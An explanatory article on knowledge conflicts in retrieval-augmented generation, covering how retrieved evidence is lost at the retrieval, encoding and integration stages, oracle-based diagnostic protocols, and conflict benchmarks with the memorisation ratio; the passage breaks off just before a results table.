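# Knowledge conflicts in retrieval-augmented generation: why evidence a model has encoded may not decide its answer

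## How a model answers from retrieved text, and where the evidence can be lost

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds the passages in a document collection that are most relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, before the model answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its training did not supply.

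A model may not answer from a passage even when the passage is in its prompt. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) gives an example about right to buy, a British scheme that lets tenants of public housing buy their homes. Asked when the scheme began, the model answers 1979, although the document in its prompt gives the correct year, 1980.

### The path from question to answer

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output and hold whatever facts it has learned. The weights stop changing when training ends. Tang and colleagues list a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what the weights then lack. Further training (fine-tuning) could add the missing material, but it requires access to the weights, takes more compute as the material grows, and can damage the model's existing abilities. The whole collection could instead be pasted into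 the prompt, but *Retrieval from Within* (2026) points out that very long prompts take a lot of compute to process, and that even models built for them remain unreliable when the relevant evidence is sparse and scattered.

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system cuts its documents into short passages, or chunks, and indexes them. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words. One encoder, a small neural network, turned each chunk $z$ into a vector $d(z)$, a list of numbers, and another turned the question $x$ into a vector $q(x)$ of the same length. The system ranked the chunks by the product $d(z)^\top q(x)$, which tends to be large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and kept the top few. Other systems match exact words or combine the two methods.

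In the simplest version of RAG, as *RAGSmith* (2025) describes it, the system then joins the top passages to the user's question and feeds this combined prompt to the model, which writes its answer as a continuation. Nothing in this step requires the model to follow the passages, because both the passages and any instruction to rely on them are just more text in the prompt.

In many newer systems, the model chooses while running whether to search, what to search for and how often. Tang and colleagues call these systems agentic and distinguish them from fixed pipelines, in which a designer sets the order of the steps. In an agentic system, the weights can determine the answer before any document is retrieved. One method prompts the model to indicate whether it already has the answer and searches only if it does not, but Tang and colleagues note that models are poor at identifying the limits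 of their knowledge. A model that assigns high confidence to 1979 might therefore never retrieve the document that gives 1980.

When the search does run, its results can strongly affect the answer. Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. Without retraining the model, they tested it with each index on questions about 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands in between. With the 2016 index, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 index, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly but only 12% of the 2016 leaders.

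The weights still contributed, though. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the same kind of system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, but much of that accuracy probably came from the weights.

### When the document and the weights disagree

A RAG system can draw an answer from the model's parametric knowledge or from a retrieved document. Parametric knowledge is the set of facts that the model learned in training and holds in its weights, also called parameters. The stored answer is the one the model gives from this knowledge alone, with no document in the prompt. The document answer is the one that the retrieved document supports. For the right to buy question, the stored answer is 1979 and the document answer is 1980.

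Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, call it a context-memory conflict when the prompt and the weights give different answers. Their survey traces such conflicts mainly to changes in the world since training and to false information planted in the documents. The right to buy case fits neither very well, since the date is decades old, the document is correct, and the model has the wrong year. Xu and colleagues regard conflicts as inevitable in RAG because the method adds documents without changing the weights. They also point out that a conflict depends on the particular model. The same document would not conflict with a model whose stored answer was 1980.

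Documents can also contradict each other, which Xu and colleagues call an inter-context conflict. If the search had returned one page with 1980 and another with 1979, the model would have had to choose between them regardless of what it had learned in training. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such conflicts and found that the models still resolve them poorly and tend to choose the evidence that comes earlier in the prompt.

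A model's memory can also contain contradictions. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, study this intra-memory conflict by training models on invented biographies, some of which give the same person two different universities. A model with this kind of conflict may answer 1979 to one wording of a question and 1980 to another. It then has no single stored answer for a retrieved document to contradict.

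What follows is mainly about context-memory conflict, which may be uncommon in practice. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that conflicts are rare in documents retrieved for real claims, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their effects. Researchers still study conflicts, partly because they can show which source a model used. If the document and the weights both give 1980, the answer 1980 could have come from either.

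### Inside the model, on one short prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "Right to buy began in 1980. The right to buy scheme started in the year", the model has to supply the next word.

It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Suppose, for simplicity, that each year is a single token.) It then replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. Every position in the prompt now has its own vector, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. The value of the sum after a given layer is the hidden state for that token at that layer. Ma and colleagues write the update at one position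 as

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + u_l$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states entering and leaving layer $l$. The first layer's input, $h_0$, is the token's vector from the table. $a_l$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and $u_l$ is the output of its feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer takes $h_{l-1} + a_l$ as input, so its output can depend on what the heads have just added.

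An attention head copies information from one position to another. At the final token, "year", a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across that position and every earlier one. The head multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results, and adds it to the stream at "year". If 0.8 of the weight falls on "1980", most of what the head adds is a transformed copy of the vector at that position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from and what it copies are separate matters. A heavy weight on "1980" therefore does not prove that the head copied the date, because it might have copied the fact that a number stood there, or that a sentence had ended.

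Unlike attention heads, feed-forward layers process each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, so a feed-forward layer at "year" has no access to the "1980" earlier in the prompt until an attention head has brought it over. On one interpretation, presented by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each unit in the layer detects a pattern in the vector it receives and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. If a unit's pattern amounts to "start date of right to buy", the vector it adds could favour 1979. Many researchers think that feed-forward layers supply much of a model's factual knowledge in this way. However, Augenstein reports experiments in which most feed-forward neurons could be removed without much change in the model's predictions,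 and suggests that attention weights may hold more knowledge than people had assumed.

After the last layer the model compares the final hidden state at "year" with one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final state is a sum, the scores are sums as well. If $w_{1980}$ and $w_{1979}$ are the vectors for the two years, and $L$ is the number of layers, then the document answer's lead over the stored answer is

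$$z(1980) - z(1979) \approx (w_{1980} - w_{1979}) \cdot \Big(h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l\Big)$$

The relation is approximate because the model also rescales the vectors along the way.

Suppose the attention heads together add 4 to 1980's lead over 1979, the feed-forward layers subtract 5, and the starting vector adds nothing. The lead is then −1, and softmax makes 1979 about 2.7 times as probable as 1980. The heads did bring the evidence across, and it is still in the sum, but the feed-forward layers' larger contribution outweighs it. Evidence can also be removed. Elhage and colleagues observe that information stays in the residual stream unless a later component removes it, which a component can do by adding the negative of what an earlier one wrote. They found hints that some heads and neurons do this. The arithmetic above counts only what each component adds to the scores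 directly, but a head can also affect them indirectly by changing what later layers receive.

### Where the evidence can be lost

The year 1980 has to get through several stages before it can become the answer, and it can fail at any of them.

In a retrieval failure, the passage never reaches the prompt. The question may be worded too differently from the document, or the model may not have searched at all. Retrieval is especially likely to fail when a question needs several facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that similarity search retrieves at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than it retrieves all the chunks a question needs.

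In an encoding failure, the passage is in the prompt, but the model's hidden states do not represent the answer it contains. The token "1980" always has a vector, but to encode the evidence, the hidden states must represent 1980 *as the year in which right to buy began*. That link can be lost when the system splits documents into chunks. If a chunk reads only "It began in 1980" and the scheme's name was left behind in a heading, the chunk contains the date but not what it refers to. Banerjee and colleagues describe losses of this sort, in which chunking removes document-level information that a question depends on. Long prompts can also interfere with encoding, because the relevant passage competes with irrelevant ones. To examine what the hidden states represent, researchers use the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's state into word scores, and probes, which are small classifiers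 trained on hidden states.

In an integration failure, the search finds the relevant passage and the model's hidden states encode its answer, but that answer does not determine the output. The integration bottleneck is the stage where this happens, between encoding the evidence and using it to determine the answer. Ma and colleagues looked for such failures by using the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank from layer to layer on 500 questions involving a knowledge conflict. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final prediction. This is good evidence that integration failures occur, but 282 in 500 is not a precise rate because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, some changes of rank may be ordinary steps in the model's computation. Later layers also may not use an answer that can be read out of a middle layer. For this reason, other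 researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal vector and measure whether the output changes.

All these failures can look the same to the user, who asks about right to buy and gets 1979 in each case. An oracle test is one way to rule out a retrieval failure, because it guarantees that the prompt contains the passage with the correct answer.

The remedies, however, are different. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the search supplies the right passage, $e$ the share of those in which the model encodes the passage's answer, and $d$ the share of those in which the encoded answer decides the output. The passage determines the answer in $r \times e \times d$ of all cases. With made-up values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70, that is about 60%. Perfect search ($r = 1$) would raise this to 66.5%, while removing every integration failure ($d = 1$) would raise it to 85.5%.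 Better search may also help a little with encoding, by keeping distracting passages out of the prompt. It cannot help with the right to buy question, where the search had already found the correct document.

The priorities change with other values. Banerjee and colleagues found that search results were the limiting factor on a benchmark of questions that each draw on several news articles. A team with that problem should work on $r$ first. Raising $d$ also carries a risk that better search does not. A model that always let the document decide would answer the right-to-buy question correctly, but it would also repeat the wrong year if the document contained one.

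## Telling a failure to retrieve from a failure to use

The calculation above used invented values for $r$, $e$ and $d$. Someone who can see a system's prompts and answers but not its hidden states can learn something about the real values by changing the prompt. Suppose a model answers 1979 when its prompt holds the search results, but 1980 when the prompt holds only the passage with the date. Then the search results caused the error, either because they lacked the passage or because they surrounded it with too much other text. If the model answers 1979 both times, better search would not have helped.

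### Four versions of every prompt

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, built a protocol around this idea. A model answers the same questions four times, and only the evidence in the prompt changes:

- **No evidence:** the question alone. A correct answer must come from parametric knowledge or a guess.
- **Oracle evidence:** only the passages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer.
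- **Full context:** the whole text, with the supporting passages somewhere among irrelevant ones.
- **Retrieved evidence:** whatever a search picks out of that text.

Xia scores answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The protocol's ratio, ONCU (oracle-reference normalized context utilization), is the fraction of the oracle evidence's benefit that the model still gets under condition $c$:

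$$\text{ONCU}(c) = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

In an invented example, a model scores 0.20 with no evidence, 0.80 with oracle evidence, 0.65 with the full text and 0.50 with retrieved passages. The oracle evidence raises the score by 0.60. The full text raises it by 0.45, so its ONCU is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Retrieval raises it by 0.30, so its ONCU is 0.50. Since the full text always contains the evidence, the missing quarter of the benefit is a failure to use it. The missing half under retrieval could be either kind of failure, and telling which requires checking how often the search returned the right passages. The ratio also doesn't account for the 0.20 by which the oracle score falls short of perfect.

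The no-evidence score helps measure how much the documents contribute to a system's answers. If two systems both score 0.60 with documents, but one scores 0.10 without them and the other scores 0.50, the documents contribute far more to the first system's answers.

The ratio makes sense only if the oracle evidence helps ($S_{\text{oracle}} > S_{\text{no}}$). If the two scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. A negative denominator is more misleading, because the result can look meaningful. Suppose a model scores 0.70 alone, 0.60 with oracle evidence and 0.50 with retrieval. ONCU is then (−0.20) / (−0.10) = 2, which suggests that retrieval delivered twice the available benefit, even though it made the answers worse.

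Oracle evidence can lower scores on real data too. On some comparison questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each combine several facts from Wikipedia, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 0.742 with no evidence and 0.703 with oracle evidence. Xia sorts questions into groups and leaves out any group with an invalid denominator, which removed 10 of this model's 38 groups. The published ratios therefore describe only groups on which evidence helps.

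On HotpotQA as a whole, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.24 with no evidence, 0.77 with oracle evidence, 0.73 with the full text and 0.59 with retrieved passages. Its ONCU was 0.91 for the full text and 0.64 for retrieval, so more of the loss came from the search than from the model's reading. The search was weak, since it matched words and returned only three chunks. A stronger search that returned 16 chunks raised the retrieval score to 0.66, still below the full text. The model failed to use the text more often on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset, where it scored 0.77 with oracle evidence but only 0.55 with the full text.

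Xia's synthetic questions gave the opposite result, with 0.54 for the full text and 0.98 for retrieval, but the full-text score is hard to trust. When Xia varied the length of the synthetic texts, the model's ONCU was 1.00 at 4,000 tokens, 0.60 at 8,000, 0.30 at 16,000 and 0.16 at 32,000. At the longest setting, nearly all the successes came from evidence in the last fifth of the text. Xia set a limit of 32,768 tokens to prevent truncation and attributes the decline to the models, but if the software had dropped all but the last 5,000 tokens or so, that would explain the scores just as well.

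An oracle prompt is also short and on the right topic, and either of those might help by itself. *Tessera* (2026) controls for this with an arbitrary chunk of similar length from the same web page. That chunk left accuracy roughly unchanged, while accuracy with the evidence chunk was 17 to 50 points higher than with the arbitrary one, depending on the dataset.

### Small models with the answer in the prompt

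Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested four models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Each model first answered the questions with no document. Pandey labelled a question *known* to a model if its answer was right and *unknown* if not, so every model starts at 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones. Pandey then added either passages from a search or an oracle passage to the prompt. The table shows the percentage correct with passages, on the 756 questions that had an oracle passage.

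| Model | Unknown, oracle | Known, search | Known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

On questions they didn't know, the models failed 85–100% of the time even when the prompt contained the answer string. The added text also made 42–100% of their previously correct answers wrong. The 100% comes from the smallest model, which knew the answers to only 11 questions. The other three lost 42–57% of their correct answers with an oracle passage and 51–64% with search results. Pandey calculates that, for the 7B model, search lowered overall accuracy by about 3 points and oracle passages raised it by about 4.

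These rates probably overstate how often small models fail to use evidence. Pandey counted any passage that contained the answer string as an oracle passage, whether or not it answered the question. One question was which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, and a passage about Danish football could count because it contained "Denmark", even if it never mentioned Jutland. The passages came from about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 76% of the questions had a match. A sample that small is unlikely to include the relevant article so often, so many of the matches may have been accidental. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by at most a point, but that is weak evidence against the problem if accidental matches made up much more than 15%. The 7B model declined to answer in 24% of its failures, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

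The scoring also required an answer to match the reference exactly, apart from case, articles and punctuation. When a model replied that workers had constructed the Eiffel Tower between 1887 and 1889, it got no credit because the reference was "1889". Pandey estimates that looser scoring would raise the 7B model from 14.6% to about 21% on unknown questions. Selection also inflates the losses on known questions, because that group includes questions the model guessed correctly, and almost any change to the prompt would make it miss some of them.

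The default prompt's instruction to answer based on the provided context might also push the model to abandon a correct answer that the passage did not support. Pandey compared this prompt with one that let the model fall back on its own knowledge and one that gave no instruction about the passages. On 200 questions with ordinary search results, the 3B model scored 12.0% with the default prompt, 12.5% with the fallback prompt and 9.0% with no instruction, against 19.5% without passages. So the default instruction does not explain the harm for this model, although the comparison did not include oracle passages.

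Xia's results also suggest that small models can use passages better than an 85% failure rate implies. Llama 3.1-8B, only slightly larger than Pandey's biggest Qwen model, went from 0.28 to 0.76 on HotpotQA when it received the annotated evidence. F1 gives partial credit, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but so large a gain is hard to reconcile with a general inability to use a passage at this size. Pandey's four models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form. Pandey did run Llama 3.1-8B uncompressed, and search results lowered its accuracy from 24.0% to at best 17.5%, but Pandey never tested it with oracle passages. The evidence that poor search results can harm small models is therefore stronger than the evidence for an 85% failure rate with good passages.

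### When search is the limit

Banerjee and colleagues, who found retrieval to be the limiting factor, tested stronger models under two conditions. In the answer-only condition, they asked the models for just the answer. In the other, which they call evidence-based generation, they also asked for the numbers of all the lines in the prompt that support the answer.

They varied the evidence separately. In one setup, the prompt contained every news article needed for a question and 20 irrelevant ones, about 241,000 characters in all. In the other, a search over all 609 articles supplied a fixed number of chunks. The table gives the percentage of 50 questions that each model answered correctly, first when it gave only an answer and then when it also gave citations.

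| Model | Needed articles supplied | 10 chunks | 50 chunks | 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 / 86 | 60 / 60 | 72 / 72 | 78 / 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 / 82 | 36 / 48 | 56 / 70 | 68 / 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 / 78 | 44 / 44 | 58 / 64 | 70 / 66 |
| *Questions with every needed fact in the prompt* | *100* | *28* | *58* | *90* |

Accuracy rises as the search finds more of the needed facts, which supports the claim that retrieval limited these models' accuracy. But the search setup was also harder, because it had to find evidence among 609 articles, while the other prompt already contained the right ones. When Banerjee and colleagues gave both methods the same 11 scientific papers, the full text still scored higher, but by only 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

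The experiment also lacks a no-evidence condition. With four chunks, GPT-5 answered 58% of the news questions correctly, although the prompt contained every needed fact for only 14% of the questions. Some of the correct answers must have come from partial evidence, memory or luck, and the design doesn't separate these.

A model can also fail at reading. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues planted a sentence in a long text, such as one saying that Stuart had been vegan for years, and asked which character could not eat brandade. The model had to find the sentence and know that brandade contains fish. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 at each text length in characters, again first for answer-only responses and then for responses with citations.

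| Model | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 / 14 | 16 / 14 | 16 / 15 | 15 / 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 / 11 | 13 / 15 | 11 / 16 | 13 / 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 / 16 | 13 / 14 | 6 / 8 | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 / 15 | 9 / 8 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 5 |

Differences of one or two answers mean little here, but the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is large. The same model got 16 and 15 out of 16 at a million characters when the question mentioned fish directly. It could evidently find the planted sentence in a text that long, at least when the question gave a clearer clue, so much of its trouble may have been in linking the sentence to brandade.

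Asking for citations also changed some scores. It helped Gemini 3 Flash at 500,000 characters, but at 10,000 characters it cut the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 8 correct answers to 1. One possible reason for the drop is that the citation prompt also required models to use only information from the text, which didn't include brandade's ingredients.

Newer models show a similar pattern with images of PDF pages. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models under four conditions much like Xia's. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.4% with the question alone, 81.7% with the right pages, 79.1% with the whole document and 74.9% with three retrieved pages. Applying Xia's ratio to these figures gives 0.96 for the whole document and 0.89 for the retrieved pages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also lost more with retrieved pages than with the whole document.

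Weaker models also had trouble reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% with the right pages but 46.1% with the whole document, which included those pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.0% to 56.0%. Gemma 3 12B has a retrieval ratio of 0.92, slightly higher than Opus 5.5's, but it scored only 39.1% with the right pages. A high ratio means only that a model does nearly as well with retrieved pages as with the right ones, so it may do badly with both.

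When a model runs its own searches, a passage may be missing because the model never searched for it. Wei (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, kept the search engine fixed and gave the model a running list of the sub-questions it still had to answer. On 1,000 multi-step questions, the number of wrong answers with needed evidence missing fell from 382 to 234. The search engine could have returned many of those passages earlier, but the model had not searched for them.

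A model may also find the right page and never open it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models to check outdated claims about sport. When Gemma 4 31B had to pick the relevant page from a list of results, it accepted 14 of 50 claims, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. With the page already in the prompt, it accepted none. The smaller Qwen3-8B still made 8 errors with the page in the prompt, down from 16 in 49.

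### The position of the evidence

A model can find evidence easier to use in one part of a prompt than in another. Earlier work reviewed in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering from many documents use material in the middle less than material near either end. Zhang and colleagues tested school maths problems at different positions in long prompts. In prompts with 64,000 tokens of other maths problems and their worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems when they were at the end and 8% when they were in the middle.

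This fall depended on the surrounding text as well as position. When that text was ordinary news and encyclopaedia prose, the same model solved 98% of problems at the end and 100% in the middle. Among the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, against 22% at the end, so the models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. When the researchers left the target in the middle and added a second copy at the end, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy returned to 96%.

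The result applies only partly to RAG. This experiment moved the whole task, whereas a RAG prompt usually keeps the question in a fixed place and varies the position of the evidence. The 88-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on a document in the middle of a prompt. The result does suggest that a passage is at more risk among similar passages, which searches tend to return.

Newer models did better, though not in every setting. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell from 100% to 68% when the test problem was surrounded by solved problems, while the scores of three other recent models changed by 4 points or less. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four models' scores fell by 18 to 54 points. Each score is based on 50 problems.

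### What the answers cannot reveal

An oracle prompt sets $r$ to 1, so the score depends only on the product $e \times d$. A model with the earlier invented values, 0.95 for encoding and 0.70 for letting the encoded answer decide, would score the same as one with the two values swapped. The first model encodes nearly every passage but often answers as if it had not, while the second fails to encode many passages but usually follows the ones it does encode. Training the second model to trust documents more would do little to raise its score. Conflict benchmarks, which choose passages that contradict the stored answer, can show that a model answered from memory, but a wrong answer on them also doesn't show whether the model encoded the passage.

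Changing the form of the evidence can hint at whether a model misread it or failed to use it. Sourati and colleagues added hand-made transcriptions of tables to prompts that already contained images of the right pages, and accuracy on table questions rose by 13 to 14 points. The models had probably misread some of the images, which would be an encoding failure. But a transcription also repeats the evidence and makes it more prominent, so it could have helped a model that had read the image correctly but not used it.

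Xia accepts that the protocol measures behaviour and that claims about internal computation need other methods, such as activation patching. Walters and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a footballer's old club and a page naming the new one, then examined the model's layers with the logit lens. In the failed cases, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers but fell below it in the last few. The model answered with the old club, just as it would have if it had never encoded the new one.

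## Benchmarks that set a document against what the model already knows

Results on a conflict benchmark depend heavily on how researchers write the contradicting document and word the prompt. The same model can reject most documents in one test and accept nearly all of them in another.

### Making a conflict question

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, built in more checks than most. They took questions from PopQA, a set about people, places and works listed in Wikidata (a public database of facts), and from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning. For each question and each model, they went through four steps:

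1. They asked the question with no document and had the model write a short passage in support of its answer. They dropped the question if the model declined to answer.
2. They picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.
3. They used a classifier to check that each passage really supported its answer.
4. They showed the model its own passage and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, because the stored answer was not firm.

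The model then saw the contradicting passage and chose among the stored answer, the document answer and "uncertain". One such passage wrongly gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France. But when a model wrongly named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. GPT-4 got almost half of the PopQA questions wrong without a document, so many of the documents that contradicted it were right. The filters also left each model with its own set of questions (9,544 of 14,267 for GPT-4, but 3,787 for Vicuna-33B), so some of the differences between models may come from the questions.

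Entity substitution, an older method that takes fewer resources, edits an existing passage. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) replaced every mention of the answer with another name, date, number, place or organisation. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. Human readers judged 84% of passages with ordinary swaps to be grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. To select facts that a model knew, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt. This is a weaker check than asking with no document, because the model may have read the answer in the passage without having stored it.

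*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConFiQA, a benchmark that also swaps names, but in passages that GPT-4 wrote. Some of its questions depend on a single fact and others on a chain of two to four. In one chain, the question is who heads the state of which the English footballer Bobby Moore is a citizen. The documents describe Moore as American and name Željko Komšić as president of the United States. Bi and colleagues chose facts about popular subjects, which most models probably know, but did not check whether each model knew them.

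Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, built six sets of facts on subjects such as capitals, authors and company founders. Later work calls them ParaConflict. Each fact comes with a one-sentence contradiction and a paragraph that elaborates the same false claim. The document is always wrong, and a model succeeds by giving the true answer, which would count as a failure on ConFiQA.

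FaithEval, which *aiXamine* (2025) describes as 4,992 pairs of questions and passages, mixes several tasks. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another, the passage contradicts itself and the model should report a conflict. In a third, the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model should follow it anyway. Only this third task sets a document against what the model already knows, so an overall FaithEval score doesn't measure how often a model follows the passage over its own memory.

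### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarise the outcome of such a test in one number, the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original (stored) answer, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substituted (document) answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the original answer 30 times, the substituted answer 50 times and something else 20 times. Its ratio is 30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5%.

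The ratio can be misleading because it excludes the other 20 answers. The table shows some of Bi and colleagues' results on ConFiQA, in percent. The "neither" column is 100 minus the sum of the first two columns.

| Model and questions | Document answer | Original answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, one false fact | 61.5 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o, one false fact | 12.1 | 56.7 | 31.2 | 82.5 |
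| Llama-3-8B, chain of false facts | 21.7 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o, chain of false facts | 1.6 | 30.3 | 68.1 | 94.8 |

On the chains, GPT-4o's ratio is 34 points higher than Llama-3-8B's, although it gave the original answer slightly less often. It gave that answer to only 30% of the questions, so its ratio of 94.8% is not the share of questions it answered from memory. Some of its other answers may have combined memory with the document. A model that accepted that Bobby Moore was American but relied on memory for the president would have answered Joe Biden, which matches neither the original answer (Charles III) nor the document answer.

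The scoring rule also raises GPT-4o's ratio if the model tends to comment on the documents. Bi and colleagues count a reply as following the document only if it does not also mention the original answer. A reply that reports the document's claim and then corrects it therefore counts as ignoring the document.

A low ratio can also mislead. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the model may never have known the original answer to some of the questions with the lowest ratios. A model that had learned nothing about right to buy could not answer "1979" from memory, so it would score 0%, the same as a model that knew the date but always followed the document.

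### Why early studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on memory, while Xie and colleagues found models highly receptive to a document that contradicted their memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) sums up the disagreement as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time in the older Longpre study and following it about 96% of the time in the newer Xie study, but neither figure summarizes its paper well.

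Longpre and colleagues' standard model was a version of Google's T5 that they had trained on Natural Questions. Its memorisation ratio was 29.5% on its own training questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% if the answer had appeared somewhere in the training set and 1.5% if it had not. Much of the memory that competed with the documents therefore came from the last round of training, on the same questions or similar ones. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), which used more realistic replacement answers, also found lower ratios on questions whose answers had not appeared in training. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, the ratio reached 50% or more in the largest T5, and a T5 trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Their main results contain no overall rate of 47%.

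The closest match for 96% in Xie and colleagues' tables comes from ChatGPT on PopQA, where its memorisation ratio was 3.7%, leaving 96.3%, when the prompt contained two contradicting passages. Under the same condition, GPT-4's ratio was 8.9% and PaLM 2's was 15.8%. On StrategyQA, Vicuna-7B's was 44.9%.

The disagreement is real, though these numbers make it look more precise than it is. Xie and colleagues directly tested whether newer models explain it by giving the same models both kinds of document. The models often kept their stored answers when the document had substituted names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but they mostly switched when the passage was newly written. The use of newer models therefore cannot fully explain why models followed the document more often in some studies.

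Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. One of their substituted passages said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The rest of the passage still fit the original name. ConFiQA also uses swapped names, so this may explain part of GPT-4o's high ratio there. Bi and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are less faithful to their documents, but those models may just be better at detecting altered passages.

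A newly written passage also tends to make its claim several times, so coherence is probably not the only difference. The one about Néma adds that the government's website lists the town as the capital and that the royal palace is there. In another test, ChatGPT saw one passage for each answer and chose the answer that contradicted its stored one 56.7% of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer, that share fell to 18.8%. Cutting down the passage that supported the stored answer made almost no difference, so ChatGPT apparently needed much more text to switch to the contradicting answer than to keep its stored one.

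Adding one passage that agrees with memory can also change the result. GPT-4's ratio rose from 8.9% with two contradicting passages to 50.3% with two contradicting passages and one supporting passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, the model had written the supporting passage itself in step 1, and the familiar wording may have made it more persuasive.

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for questions that have a single factual answer. For about 25% of them, the top results supported more than one answer. When two pages disagree, at least one must contradict whatever answer a model has stored, so conflicts with memory may be more common than Augenstein's evidence from fact-checking suggests. But Liu and colleagues defined conflict loosely, counting pages that only seem to answer the question.

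### Five models and three kinds of prompt

Jeripity Venkata, who argues that researchers have been comparing different situations, tested three of them on the same five models. The questions came from PopQA, and each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film.

In the simplest condition, the prompt contained the false sentence and then the question. In another, the model first answered the question without a document. It then received a message that a new source disagreed, along with the false sentence and the same question. These two conditions used 450 questions. In a third comparison, on 100 questions, the prompt instructed the model to use either only the document or only its own knowledge.

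The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

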